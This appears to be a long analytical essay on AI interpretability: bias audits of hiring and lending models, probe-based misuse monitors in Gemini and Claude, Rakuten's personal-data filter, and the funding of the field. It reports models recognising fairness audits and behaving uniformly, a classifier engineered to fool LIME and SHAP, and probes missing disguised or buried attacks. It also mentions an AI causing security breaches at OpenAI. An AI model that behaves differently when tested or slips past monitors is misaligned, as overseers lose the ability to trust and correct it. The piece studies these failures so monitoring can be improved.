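*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used Karvonen and Marks's résumés and found gaps of about 3 to 5 points, again in favour of women and Black candidates. The method is entirely black-box. An AI model reads 30 applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision, and the system tests each one by adding it to applications or removing it. The system found that one model favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. When the team secretly planted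 biases in a model, the system detected 34 of 40. This weakens one of the better arguments for examining a model's internals, that paired applications can only test for a bias someone has already thought of. An AI model can now suggest much of what to test, though the method will miss any bias the model doesn't suggest.

The newest models may be fairer. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five of them on hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no difference between groups that survived statistical correction. But it used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks had found that bias could stay hidden until they added realistic detail. The models also detected obvious audits. When asked to rank identical applications under different names, they gave every candidate the same rank, and when asked later what the request was for, they usually answered that it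 was a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran had to disguise the comparison by mixing in candidates of different quality.

Editing a model to reduce bias has a weaker record than measuring the bias. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) edited a larger set of directions in two small models. This cut one model's bias in simulated university admissions by 37% to 57%, but changing the prompt's format could make the edit fail, so an employer can't assume that an edit that works on one prompt will work on another.

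### When a fair model still encodes race

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) argue in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that auditors should examine a model's internals as well as its outputs. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It approved 27.3% of those with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names, but its activations differed between the two versions. When the researchers multiplied the average difference in activations by 40 and added it in the middle layers for applications with White names, nearly all of the 32 approvals they tested became refusals. Opposite edits for refused applications with Black names had much less effect.

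This experiment shows that information about race could influence the model if something amplified it, but not that race affects any real applicant. The paired test had already suggested that names made no difference with the standard prompt. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) also distinguishes between detecting a trait and acting on it.

Tripathy and Buckmann's result about prompts is more worrying. They had another AI model search for instructions that would bias the lender without openly asking for bias. One instruction told the lender to judge an applicant's social standing partly from her name. Approvals fell to 10.0% for Black names, against 37.6% for White ones. But an auditor who repeated the paired test with the new prompt would see this gap immediately, so the result is mainly a reason to retest whenever the prompt changes.

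Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record on this problem. Tripathy and Buckmann couldn't find features for race with them. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found one that responded to "African American" in medical notes but also to incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine. Strengthening it made the model more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent, and the model's stated reasons never mentioned race. Removing the feature cut the share of Black patients in invented cases of cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes cut it to 64%. Removing it was less successful on realistic clinical tasks. The feature was more useful as a clue to a stereotype that doctors could then test for.

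### A biased classifier with innocent explanations

An auditor might instead use LIME or SHAP to find out which inputs mattered. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest company could pass such an audit. Both methods query the model with many altered copies of a case, which often look unrealistic, like a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The team built a classifier that decided by race when a record looked real and by an irrelevant input when it looked like an altered copy.

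When tested on criminal records from Florida, this classifier discriminated against real people, while LIME's explanations attributed its decisions to the irrelevant input. SHAP was harder to fool, but the attack often worked on it too. Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

Either the source code or the selection rates for real defendants would have exposed the classifier. Paired records would have exposed it only if they were realistic enough to pass its check. Attribution scores are therefore poor evidence of fairness when the company under audit has a reason to cheat. This is a more serious problem than the company's freedom to choose among honest explanations.

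### How much access auditors need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a model. With queries alone, an auditor has to guess which inputs will reveal a fault, can't study the model's parts separately, and learns little about what causes a fault or how to fix it. With access to the weights, an auditor can search for failures systematically, examine activations, and retrain the model slightly to see what it has learned to suppress. The paper argues that auditors should also see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

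Companies reply that auditors could leak trade secrets or even the weights, which would let a thief run the model and remove its safeguards. As a compromise, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, as financial auditors do.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum and examines when auditors need more. It notes that queries carry less risk, work on any kind of model, and show how the system really behaves. Black-box access seems the better place to start when testing for discrimination. Auditors could learn a great deal from records of who applied and who got through, the exact prompt the employer uses, and permission to submit paired applications. Outsiders usually have none of these for a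 commercial hiring tool, and a company can supply all of them without giving up its model's weights.

### Which questions need internals

| Question | Cheapest good evidence |
|---|---|
| Do fewer women than men get through? | Selection rates for real applicants |
| Does a name change the decision? | Paired applications, using the employer's own prompt |
| Has an update or a new prompt introduced a bias? | The same pairs again |
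| Does a college matter because it suggests race? | Paired applications, before and after an edit to internals |
| How can a developer remove a bias across many prompts? | An edit to internals, checked with paired applications |

The case for examining a model's internals is strongest when other details hint at a protected trait such as race or gender. As *PopResume* (2026) notes, swapping demographic details can reveal a disparity without showing how it arises. Removing names still leaves other clues. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found signs of gender in the wording of German résumés written by AI, and nobody can list every phrase that might reveal an applicant's gender. An edit to the internal direction a model uses for gender could cover many such clues at once, as Karvonen and Marks's edit for race covered colleges that hinted at an applicant's race.

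But they compared their edit only with instructions in the prompt. An employer could also extract a fixed list of qualifications from each résumé and score only the list, as a bank could with mortgage papers. That would remove most clues in the wording without access to the model's internals. Nobody seems to have tested which approach leaves less bias or picks better candidates.

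## Making AI products more reliable

An employer that buys a résumé screener wants it to be fair, but also wants it to work without losing applications, inventing qualifications or sending one candidate's details to another. A product's reliability depends on how often it fails, how much harm each failure does, and whether anyone can catch the failure in time.

Suppose a bank's chatbot answers a million questions a month and gets 0.2% of them wrong. If each of those 2,000 errors costs the bank €50 on average, the total is €100,000. A monitor that holds back 80% of the wrong answers prevents €80,000 of this loss. If it also holds back 0.5% of the good answers, and staff have to deal with everything it stops at €4 each, they handle about 6,600 answers for about €26,000. The monitor is then worth about €54,000 a month.

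The commercial argument for interpretability research is that buyers of AI products lose money when the products fail, that methods using a model's internals reduce those failures, and that buyers will therefore pay for the methods. This argument doesn't depend on the risk of catastrophe. Buyers do lose money to failures. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had misinformed him about refunds. But the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own website, so a program that compared the two could have caught the error without using the model's internals.

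Buyers will also pay only for an improvement on the next best option. If a separate checking model catches the same errors for the bank at €10,000 a month, a monitor that reads internals at almost no running cost is worth €10,000 a month, not €54,000. Sellers tend to leave out this comparison. In a 2025 paper by the consultancy Deloitte, a manager at Anthropic says that the company's interpretability work "will become essential for responsible AI deployment in regulated industries". This is a seller's forecast and needs to be supported by evidence from products.

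### How a linear probe works and what it costs

Most of that evidence concerns probes. Suppose the bank doesn't allow its chatbot to give investment advice, and an engineer wants to detect messages that ask for it. She builds a linear probe in four steps:

1. She collects messages and labels each one 1 if it asks for investment advice and 0 if it doesn't.
2. She runs them through the chatbot's model and saves the activations from one layer, which gives a list of numbers *x* for each token.
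3. A training program chooses a list of weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *p*, in the formula below, comes out close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second.
4. She picks a threshold using other labelled messages, and the product flags any new message for which *p* is above it.

The formula is

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. For example, if there are only two activations, with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, a token with activations (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so *p* is 0.82. A token with activations (0.2, 0.6) scores −1.2, so *p* is 0.23. The simplest way to get *p* for a whole message is to average its tokens' scores and then apply σ.

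In a large model, *x* might contain 8,192 numbers. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each, or about 16,000 operations per token. A separate checking model with 8 billion parameters does about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token, which is roughly a million times as many.

The saving depends on the chatbot having already computed the activations, and on having access to them. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, which the makers of leading models usually don't share. A company that rents such a model can run a second, open model just to read its activations, but then it has to perform those 16 billion operations.

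### Probes in Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic have full access to their own models, and both use probes to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in Gemini. The task was to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble ordinary security questions.

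The simplest probe, which averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt, failed badly on long prompts. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 3 each, and the other 990 tokens in the prompt score −2. The average is −1.95, so the probe doesn't flag the prompt. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens would score this prompt at 3. But the longer a prompt is, the more likely it is that some harmless phrase in it will score highly by accident. The team's chosen probe deals with both problems by first passing the activations through a small neural network and learning which tokens in each group of ten to weight most heavily.

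The overall error in this table is a weighted average over nine kinds of test, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Monitor | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Chosen probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
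| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The chosen probe did better than the smallest language model and nearly as well as a larger one, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it would work poorly on its own. On short prompts, it wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests and missed 8.6% of attacks. At those rates, if 100 out of a million requests were harmful, it would flag 91 of them along with about 7,000 harmless ones.

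The team therefore had the probe decide the clear cases and sent the doubtful ones to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide. The combination doesn't solve the problem of determined attackers. When another AI model rewrote harmful requests to disguise them, the chosen probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. All of these figures come from test sets, not from real use.

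Anthropic's system works in a similar way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude as it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a small Claude model trained for the purpose also reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025 without letting it block anyone. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the small model, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

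The whole system used about 40 times less computing power than having one classifier read everything, but the probe accounts for only part of that saving. An earlier design with two ordinary classifiers, a lightweight one and a better one, had already cut computing power by a factor of 5.4, helped by newer models and more efficient software. Replacing the lightweight classifier with a probe cut it by a further factor of eight. The system with the probe refused slightly more queries than the earlier design, which refused 0.036%.

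But the probe and the separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two such classifiers did, so combining the probe with the classifier caught more attacks. This is a better argument for using a model's internals than cost alone, because language models keep getting cheaper.

Google and Anthropic pay for their own monitors, so their interest in low costs is believable. But Anthropic built this system to stop people from getting help with weapons that could kill huge numbers of people, and might not have built it if such a catastrophe were impossible. Google's probes are easier to explain by ordinary commercial motives, because cybercrime would cost companies money even without that risk. The same cost calculation applies to any monitor that has to check every message, including one that detects investment advice.

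### Personal data at Rakuten

The Japanese internet company Rakuten wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of customers' messages to its AI agents before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), written by staff of both companies, describes how they built the filter. For privacy reasons, they trained it on invented messages, but it had to work on real ones in both Japanese and English.

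Rakuten and Goodfire ran an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside Rakuten's AI agents and tried several kinds of detector on its activations. Some read the activations directly, and others read features from a sparse autoencoder. The feature-based detectors missed less personal data in real messages, and Rakuten put them into service. Goodfire calls this the first known use of sparse autoencoders by a business to monitor a language model.

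The best detector had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96%. Prompting the same Llama model to find personal data gave only 51%. Larger models could match the detector when prompted, but cost from 10 times (GPT-5 Mini) to 500 times (Claude Opus 4.1) as much. The saving is much smaller than a million-fold because Rakuten has to run Llama to get the activations. On a page aimed at customers, Goodfire gives the range as 15 to 500 times.

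The most important comparison is with DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model that the team trained directly to find personal data. DeBERTa matched the detector at finding the exact boundaries of each item and did better at finding at least part of each one. Reading a model's internals therefore worked much better than asking the same model a question, but no better than training a smaller model for the task.

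Goodfire admits that some companies would do better with a fine-tuned model. It argues that with probes, a company already running Llama for this purpose can add a detector for another rule at almost no cost and without affecting existing detectors. This argument is good for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but weak for one that only wants to remove phone numbers.

Rakuten's decision to use the filter is better evidence than Goodfire's own claims, because Rakuten suffers if the filter fails. But the two companies don't compare the number of leaks before and after adopting it, so their results show that the detector is good but not yet that the product is more reliable. The results also may not apply to other tasks. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, discusses why features sometimes do worse than raw activations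 at detecting invented facts, harmful intent and even personal data.

### Experiments at Barclays

People often name banks as the natural customers for interpretability because regulators expect banks to understand the models they use. Tatsat and Shater (2025), both analysts at Barclays, make that case in *Beyond the Black Box*. They believe their paper is the first to apply mechanistic interpretability to language models in finance. They use sparse autoencoders to find features related to the sentiment of financial text, to bias and to invented facts. A bank could then monitor those features while a model runs, or adjust them.

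The authors work for a potential buyer, so they have less reason than a vendor to exaggerate. But they present experiments, not a system that Barclays depends on, and they acknowledge that few companies have adopted such methods. Tatsat was still making the case a year later in a conference talk, which Bochman (2026) summarises in *Beyond the black box*. The paper shows that someone at a large bank wants these tools, but not that they have saved the bank any money.

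### Steering against prompting

Steering might prevent failures that a monitor can only catch. For example, a company could strengthen a model's feature for politeness or weaken one for inventing facts. The obvious alternative is to put instructions in the prompt, which costs the company almost nothing.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 500 concepts on two of Google's open Gemma models. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model scored each answer on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was, giving 0, 1 or 2 on each. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scored 2, 2 and 1 got 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and any zero made the overall score zero. A separate test measured how well each method detected the concepts,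 using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
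| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting was clearly the best method for steering, and its lead was larger on the bigger of the two models. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction that reveals a concept may be almost useless for controlling it. Counting words detected concepts nearly as well as a probe, which suggests the examples were fairly easy to tell apart.

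The result is hard to dismiss as an outsider's attack, because Potts, who defends the field against its sceptics, co-wrote the paper. But it partly reflects the quality of the automatically written descriptions that the team used to choose features, many of which were poor. When the team used labelled examples to choose each feature instead, the sparse autoencoders' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though their steering score didn't improve.

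Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better steering by choosing features that matched the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They also set the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, their scores came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, but they did not rerun LoRA on these new, simpler concepts. Prompting scored higher on them than it had before, and LoRA might have too, so the gap may have closed less than it seems.

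Prompting still worked better than feature steering. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model, and think this makes it less useful in products than in research. Steering can be valuable when a prompt would defeat the purpose, such as when developers want to see how a model behaves without recognizing a test. Telling the model that nobody is testing it would raise the possibility of a test. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on this problem, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

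### What sparse autoencoders lose

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders made worse detectors than plain probes. They trained detectors for harmful requests and tested them on other collections of prompts, which disguised the harmful requests in new ways. Google DeepMind had expected sparse autoencoders to do better, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should not pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar inputs.

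The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples well. One with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe fitted to the autoencoder's rebuilt activations also did worse than one fitted to the originals, so the autoencoder had lost some of the information the probe used.

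As a result, the team gave its research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later raised a more basic doubt. It found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features used to build an artificial dataset.

The linear probe's near-perfect score also needs caution, because the test did not include very long prompts. Within a year, researchers at the same company found that a simple linear probe missed 99% of attacks in such prompts. In Rakuten's results, the features held up better in the move from invented to real messages. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons, including its smaller autoencoder, the use of Japanese, and the need to judge each token separately. Nobody has yet shown which of these matters, so a company choosing between the two methods would have to test both on its own data.

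### Language models sold as interpretable

A start-up called Guide Labs wants to train language models that are interpretable from the start, so that they don't have to be explained afterwards. Its models are meant to base their answers on named concepts, as the concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays does, but they handle text on any subject. The company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a "concept module" that every prediction has to pass through. If it works as intended, a company using the model could see which concepts led to a word and reduce the influence of an unwanted concept without retraining.

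Adding a concept module might make a model worse. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that its model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That would be a good result, but it doesn't isolate the module's effect, because the other models also differ in design and data quality. A buyer would learn more from comparing Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model trained on the same data without the module.

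Four months later, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reported that capability and interpretability both improve as models grow, over a thousandfold range of computing power. This answers the worry that the approach works only for tiny models. Interpretability may still reduce capability, though, since opaque models also improve with size and could be more capable at every size.

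It is also unclear how well the named concepts explain the output. A critic in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* argues that training the module to agree with labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts don't cause its decisions. Guide Labs shows examples where turning down a concept removed it from the text. This is the right kind of test, but a harder one would be whether the concepts account for a decision that matters to a buyer, such as why the model recommended refusing a claim. All of the performance figures come from Guide Labs, and its 8-billion-parameter model competes with much stronger ones that companies can rent.

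### Why the simplest methods reached products first

Probes have proved useful as monitors that need little compute, usually with a larger model checking the doubtful cases. The probes in use aren't always strictly linear, but they are tiny compared with the models they monitor. Sparse autoencoders have one documented success, at Rakuten, though a fine-tuned model did at least as well there. Steering is more useful for testing models than for running them, and models built to be interpretable have not yet been proven with customers. None of the monitors at Google, Anthropic or Rakuten relies on a circuit.

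Simple methods suit companies because a company can usually name the failure it wants to prevent. It can then label examples and train a probe directly on them. A sparse autoencoder has to represent everything in the activations without those labels, and may discard information the company needs. A company can also measure a probe's false alarms and misses on new messages and calculate what they cost. It would be much harder to estimate the financial value of a partial explanation of how the model works.

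But a probe doesn't explain anything to the company that uses it. It can detect that a user is probably asking for investment advice without showing why the chatbot would answer. The commercial argument therefore supports reading a model's internals much more strongly than it supports understanding them.

Understanding a model can still keep a company from deploying a bad probe. While preparing their test, Smith and colleagues looked at which features best separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and found that one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe trained on that data might have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that a request was harmless. The team isn't sure it would have noticed the problem using probes alone. It cleaned up the data before training the probe that later beat the sparse autoencoders.

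## Who pays for interpretability research, and why

Google can justify using a probe by the money it saves over having a larger model do the same checks. Nobody can yet justify most other interpretability research that way, so it depends on funders who will pay before they know whether it will be useful. So far, these funders have been governments, foundations worried about AI risk, AI companies and venture capital funds.

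A funder's stated motive can differ from the researcher's, and the money may buy something that neither of them mentions. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, which led the investment, expects Goodfire to help businesses understand and control their AI systems. Amodei, whose company Anthropic also invested, says that people's understanding of AI must keep pace with its abilities, and calls mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for the responsible development of powerful AI. Patrick Hsu, co-founder of the Arc Institute, which developed the DNA model Evo 2, says Goodfire's tools are speeding up his organisation's discoveries. The money went into research and into Ember, a software platform for examining and changing models. An engineer who joined Goodfire because she fears a catastrophe could have spent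 her time improving Ember for biologists.

How much interpretability research would remain without the fear of catastrophe depends mostly on funders' motives, because these determine whether the money would still be there. It also depends on researchers' motives, since some researchers might choose other work. Funding announcements are weak evidence of either, because companies choose which remarks to publish.

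### Governments and foundations

In 2017, well before chatbots became popular, DARPA, the American military's research agency, began a four-year programme on explainable AI. Its planners wanted users to understand AI systems and know when to trust them. They had in mind people such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to act on a program's recommendation, or an operator who needs to know why an autonomous vehicle changed course. The case for funding the programme did not depend on a risk of catastrophe. Most of the money went to developing new ways of explaining individual decisions and testing whether those explanations helped users.

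In 2024 the National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers experiment on the internals of open models too large for them to run themselves. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a new DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness. The plan's reason was that the military can't easily use systems whose behaviour it can't predict, especially where lives are at stake. The plan set no budget for the programme.

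The main British scheme, the Alignment Project, funds research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, and interpretability is only one of the subjects it covers. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and its partners.

Foundations worried about AI risk have given larger sums. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. The call covered 21 research areas, and only some of them involved models' internals, so the total is a poor estimate of what the foundation spends on interpretability.

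### The AI companies' own teams

AI companies probably spend more on interpretability than these schemes do, but they don't publish the amounts. A team of 50 researchers, at $1 million each per year in pay and computing power, would cost $50 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy's entire call.

The companies' commercial and safety motives are hard to separate. When Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek a commercial advantage from interpretability, he added that competitors who didn't want this should invest more in it themselves. He wrote this partly to persuade companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI to do more of the research, which he wanted mainly for safety. He therefore had a reason to talk about profit even if he expected little of it. If he was right about the profit, Anthropic would keep paying for some of this work even if AI could never cause a catastrophe.

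Some of this money buys things with ordinary commercial value, such as the probes in Claude and Gemini. But probes are a small part of the teams' work, and a company that wanted only probes could employ far fewer researchers.

### Goodfire's investors

Venture capital funds invest to make a profit, so they might keep funding interpretability research even if people's fears about AI changed. Goodfire is the best test of this because it has raised far more than other start-ups that specialise in interpretability.

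*Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) described a company that would help developers debug their AI systems. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its launch, and another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in a round led by the fund B Capital. By then it had two main lines of business. One was designing and monitoring AI models, and the other was using them to make scientific discoveries. It named the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners.

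In the same announcement, Goodfire cites almost every motive for interpretability research, including its staff's curiosity about neural networks, new knowledge in biology, customers' need to debug their models, and making powerful AI safe. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to balance profit against a public purpose, and it describes safety as fundamental to its mission. Its investors are just as varied, and include Salesforce's venture fund, which has an obvious interest in business software, and Juniper Ventures, which specialises in AI safety start-ups. Goodfire didn't publish how much each invested.

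### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. That summer, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher who argues that most neurons are understandable.

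A price above $5 billion would have been at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays the report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in some other way, and he leaves readers to judge its motives. They are hard to infer from the refusal, because a founder could refuse either to get a higher price next year or to do more for safety as an independent company.

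The two companies made a smaller agreement instead. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations whose staff would work inside OpenAI to assess its models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will examine models' internals to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them.

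The other three assessors do work closer to outside inspection. Apollo Research will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent conclusions for the public as well as for the company. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role closely resembles contract work, and he seems right, since a company that wants its models to work properly could hire Goodfire to do the same job.

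Outside researchers criticised the whole scheme for falling short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had narrow assignments, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. The restrictions matter a great deal for an independent assessment of OpenAI but less for debugging, as long as Goodfire can see the models it is supposed to debug.

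OpenAI's motive is therefore unclear. It had reason to fear something much worse than the summer's breaches. But breaking into other companies' computers is bad for any business, and a firm in that position would want to know what went wrong even if nothing worse could happen.

### Where the revenue could come from

Goodfire will eventually need enough revenue to justify its valuation. If investors pay ten times annual revenue, a valuation of $1.25 billion requires $125 million a year, and one of $5 billion requires $500 million. The money could come from scientific clients, from businesses that run open models, or from the companies that train the most advanced models.

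Scientific clients suit Goodfire's tools because they often have their own models and can give Goodfire full access. But if each client paid $1 million a year, Goodfire would need 125 of them to reach the lower figure. A new drug or blood test could be worth far more than these fees, but to benefit, Goodfire would have to negotiate a share of the profits and then wait years for laboratory work and clinical trials, which most candidates fail.

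Many more businesses could run open models, as Rakuten does. Goodfire now offers them Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments on a customer's own models. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists language models, life sciences, robotics and vision among Silico's uses. If Silico works well, Goodfire can serve more customers without hiring a team of researchers for each. But many businesses have no access to the internals of the models they rent, and others could do as well by fine-tuning a small model, as Rakuten could have.

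Other start-ups want the same business customers. Resect AI raised $25 million in September 2026 to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that language models present as fact. GeekWire reports that its software examines the inside of a language model as it runs and tries to intervene before it produces a false statement. SiliconANGLE's *Resect launches with $25M to reduce hallucinations in AI models* (2026) describes the product as an accountability layer for businesses. Resect has a clear motive unrelated to catastrophe, but it still has to show that its method works better than checking answers against a reliable source.

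Guide Labs avoids the problem of access by building its own models, and raised $9 million to do so, according to Pulse 2.0's *Guide Labs*. Its founder, Julius Adebayo, led the experiments in which people using heat maps and other explanations failed to reject faulty models. Those results give him a good scientific reason to want models that don't need explaining afterwards. But his company has to compete with everyone who sells a language model, whereas Goodfire can sell its tools to some of them.

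The companies that train the most advanced models have by far the largest budgets. If one of them spends $5 billion a year on training and better diagnosis saves 2% of that, the tools are worth $100 million a year to that company alone. But there are only a handful of such companies, and they have their own interpretability teams. They can copy published methods or hire Goodfire's researchers. They also have secrets to protect from one another, and Goodfire has ties to two of them, since Anthropic owns part of it and its staff work inside OpenAI. The assessors' agreements with OpenAI include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest, but a rival might still prefer a supplier with no such ties.

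The largest reported sum came from one of these companies, which is some evidence that the money exists. But OpenAI was considering buying the whole company, and buyers sometimes pay for a small group of researchers without expecting much revenue from their products. An investor can make a good return from such a sale even if businesses never buy many interpretability tools. The return would then depend on how much an AI company wants those researchers, and a company afraid of losing control of its models might pay more.

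### What academics gain from the work

University researchers, who rarely sell anything, need papers that reviewers accept and other researchers cite, because such papers bring jobs and grants. A discovery about how a model stores facts can make a very good paper even if no engineer ever uses it.

Orgad and colleagues think this has gone too far. They argue that the field should judge its work by whether someone outside interpretability can use it to make a decision or change a system, and whether the researchers have tested that use under realistic conditions. They report that 21.8% of the papers at one workshop were flagged as insufficiently actionable, though one workshop's judgement can't be extended to the whole field. A flagged paper may also be good science. The study of modular addition, one of the field's best results, would do badly by this standard.

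The citation evidence is more favourable. *From Insights to Actions* (2024), by Marius Mosbach and colleagues, analysed a citation network of more than 185,000 papers, drawn from two major language-processing conferences held between 2018 and 2023 and from work connected with them. Researchers outside interpretability and analysis often cited papers from that area. The team also surveyed 138 people in language processing, many of whom said they used findings from interpretability work and considered them important.

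They then read 556 papers to see how authors used the work they cited. Many new methods did build on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers from outside the area usually cited such findings without being driven by them. For example, the designer of a new language model might cite a study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, but choose the design by trying several and keeping the one that scored best. The study gets a citation whether or not it influenced the design, so an academic has little reason to do the slower work of finding out whether anyone can use the result.

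These incentives would likely sustain academic research even if people lost interest in catastrophe. Reviewers accepted papers on saliency maps and probes long before most reviewers worried about AI risk. The topics would probably shift, though, because grants and the free models and tools that AI companies release also influence what academics study.

### How much of the money would remain

The table gives rough guesses about what each funder would do if everyone knew that AI could never cause a catastrophe. The last row adds up the rounds described above for Goodfire, Resect and Guide Labs.

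| Source | Published amount | Likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation's service for studying open models | $9 million | Nearly all |
| UK Alignment Project, all subjects | £15 million | Little |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, all subjects | about $40 million | Very little |
| AI companies' own teams | none | Monitoring and debugging, less basic research |
| Venture capital in three start-ups | $241 million | Perhaps most, at lower valuations |

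The amounts cover different periods and purposes, so a combined total would be meaningless. Still, investors hoping for a profit appear to have provided more of the publicly reported money than foundations worried about AI risk. If only these funders' stated goals mattered, funding for much of the field would look secure.

But these sources of money depend on one another. Much of the work on circuits and sparse autoencoders came from Anthropic, whose founders started it largely out of concern about AI's dangers. Goodfire uses methods from this work and hires people trained in the same field, and its investors may be counting on AI companies' fears to create customers. Without such fears, some venture investors might have had no interpretability companies to invest in.

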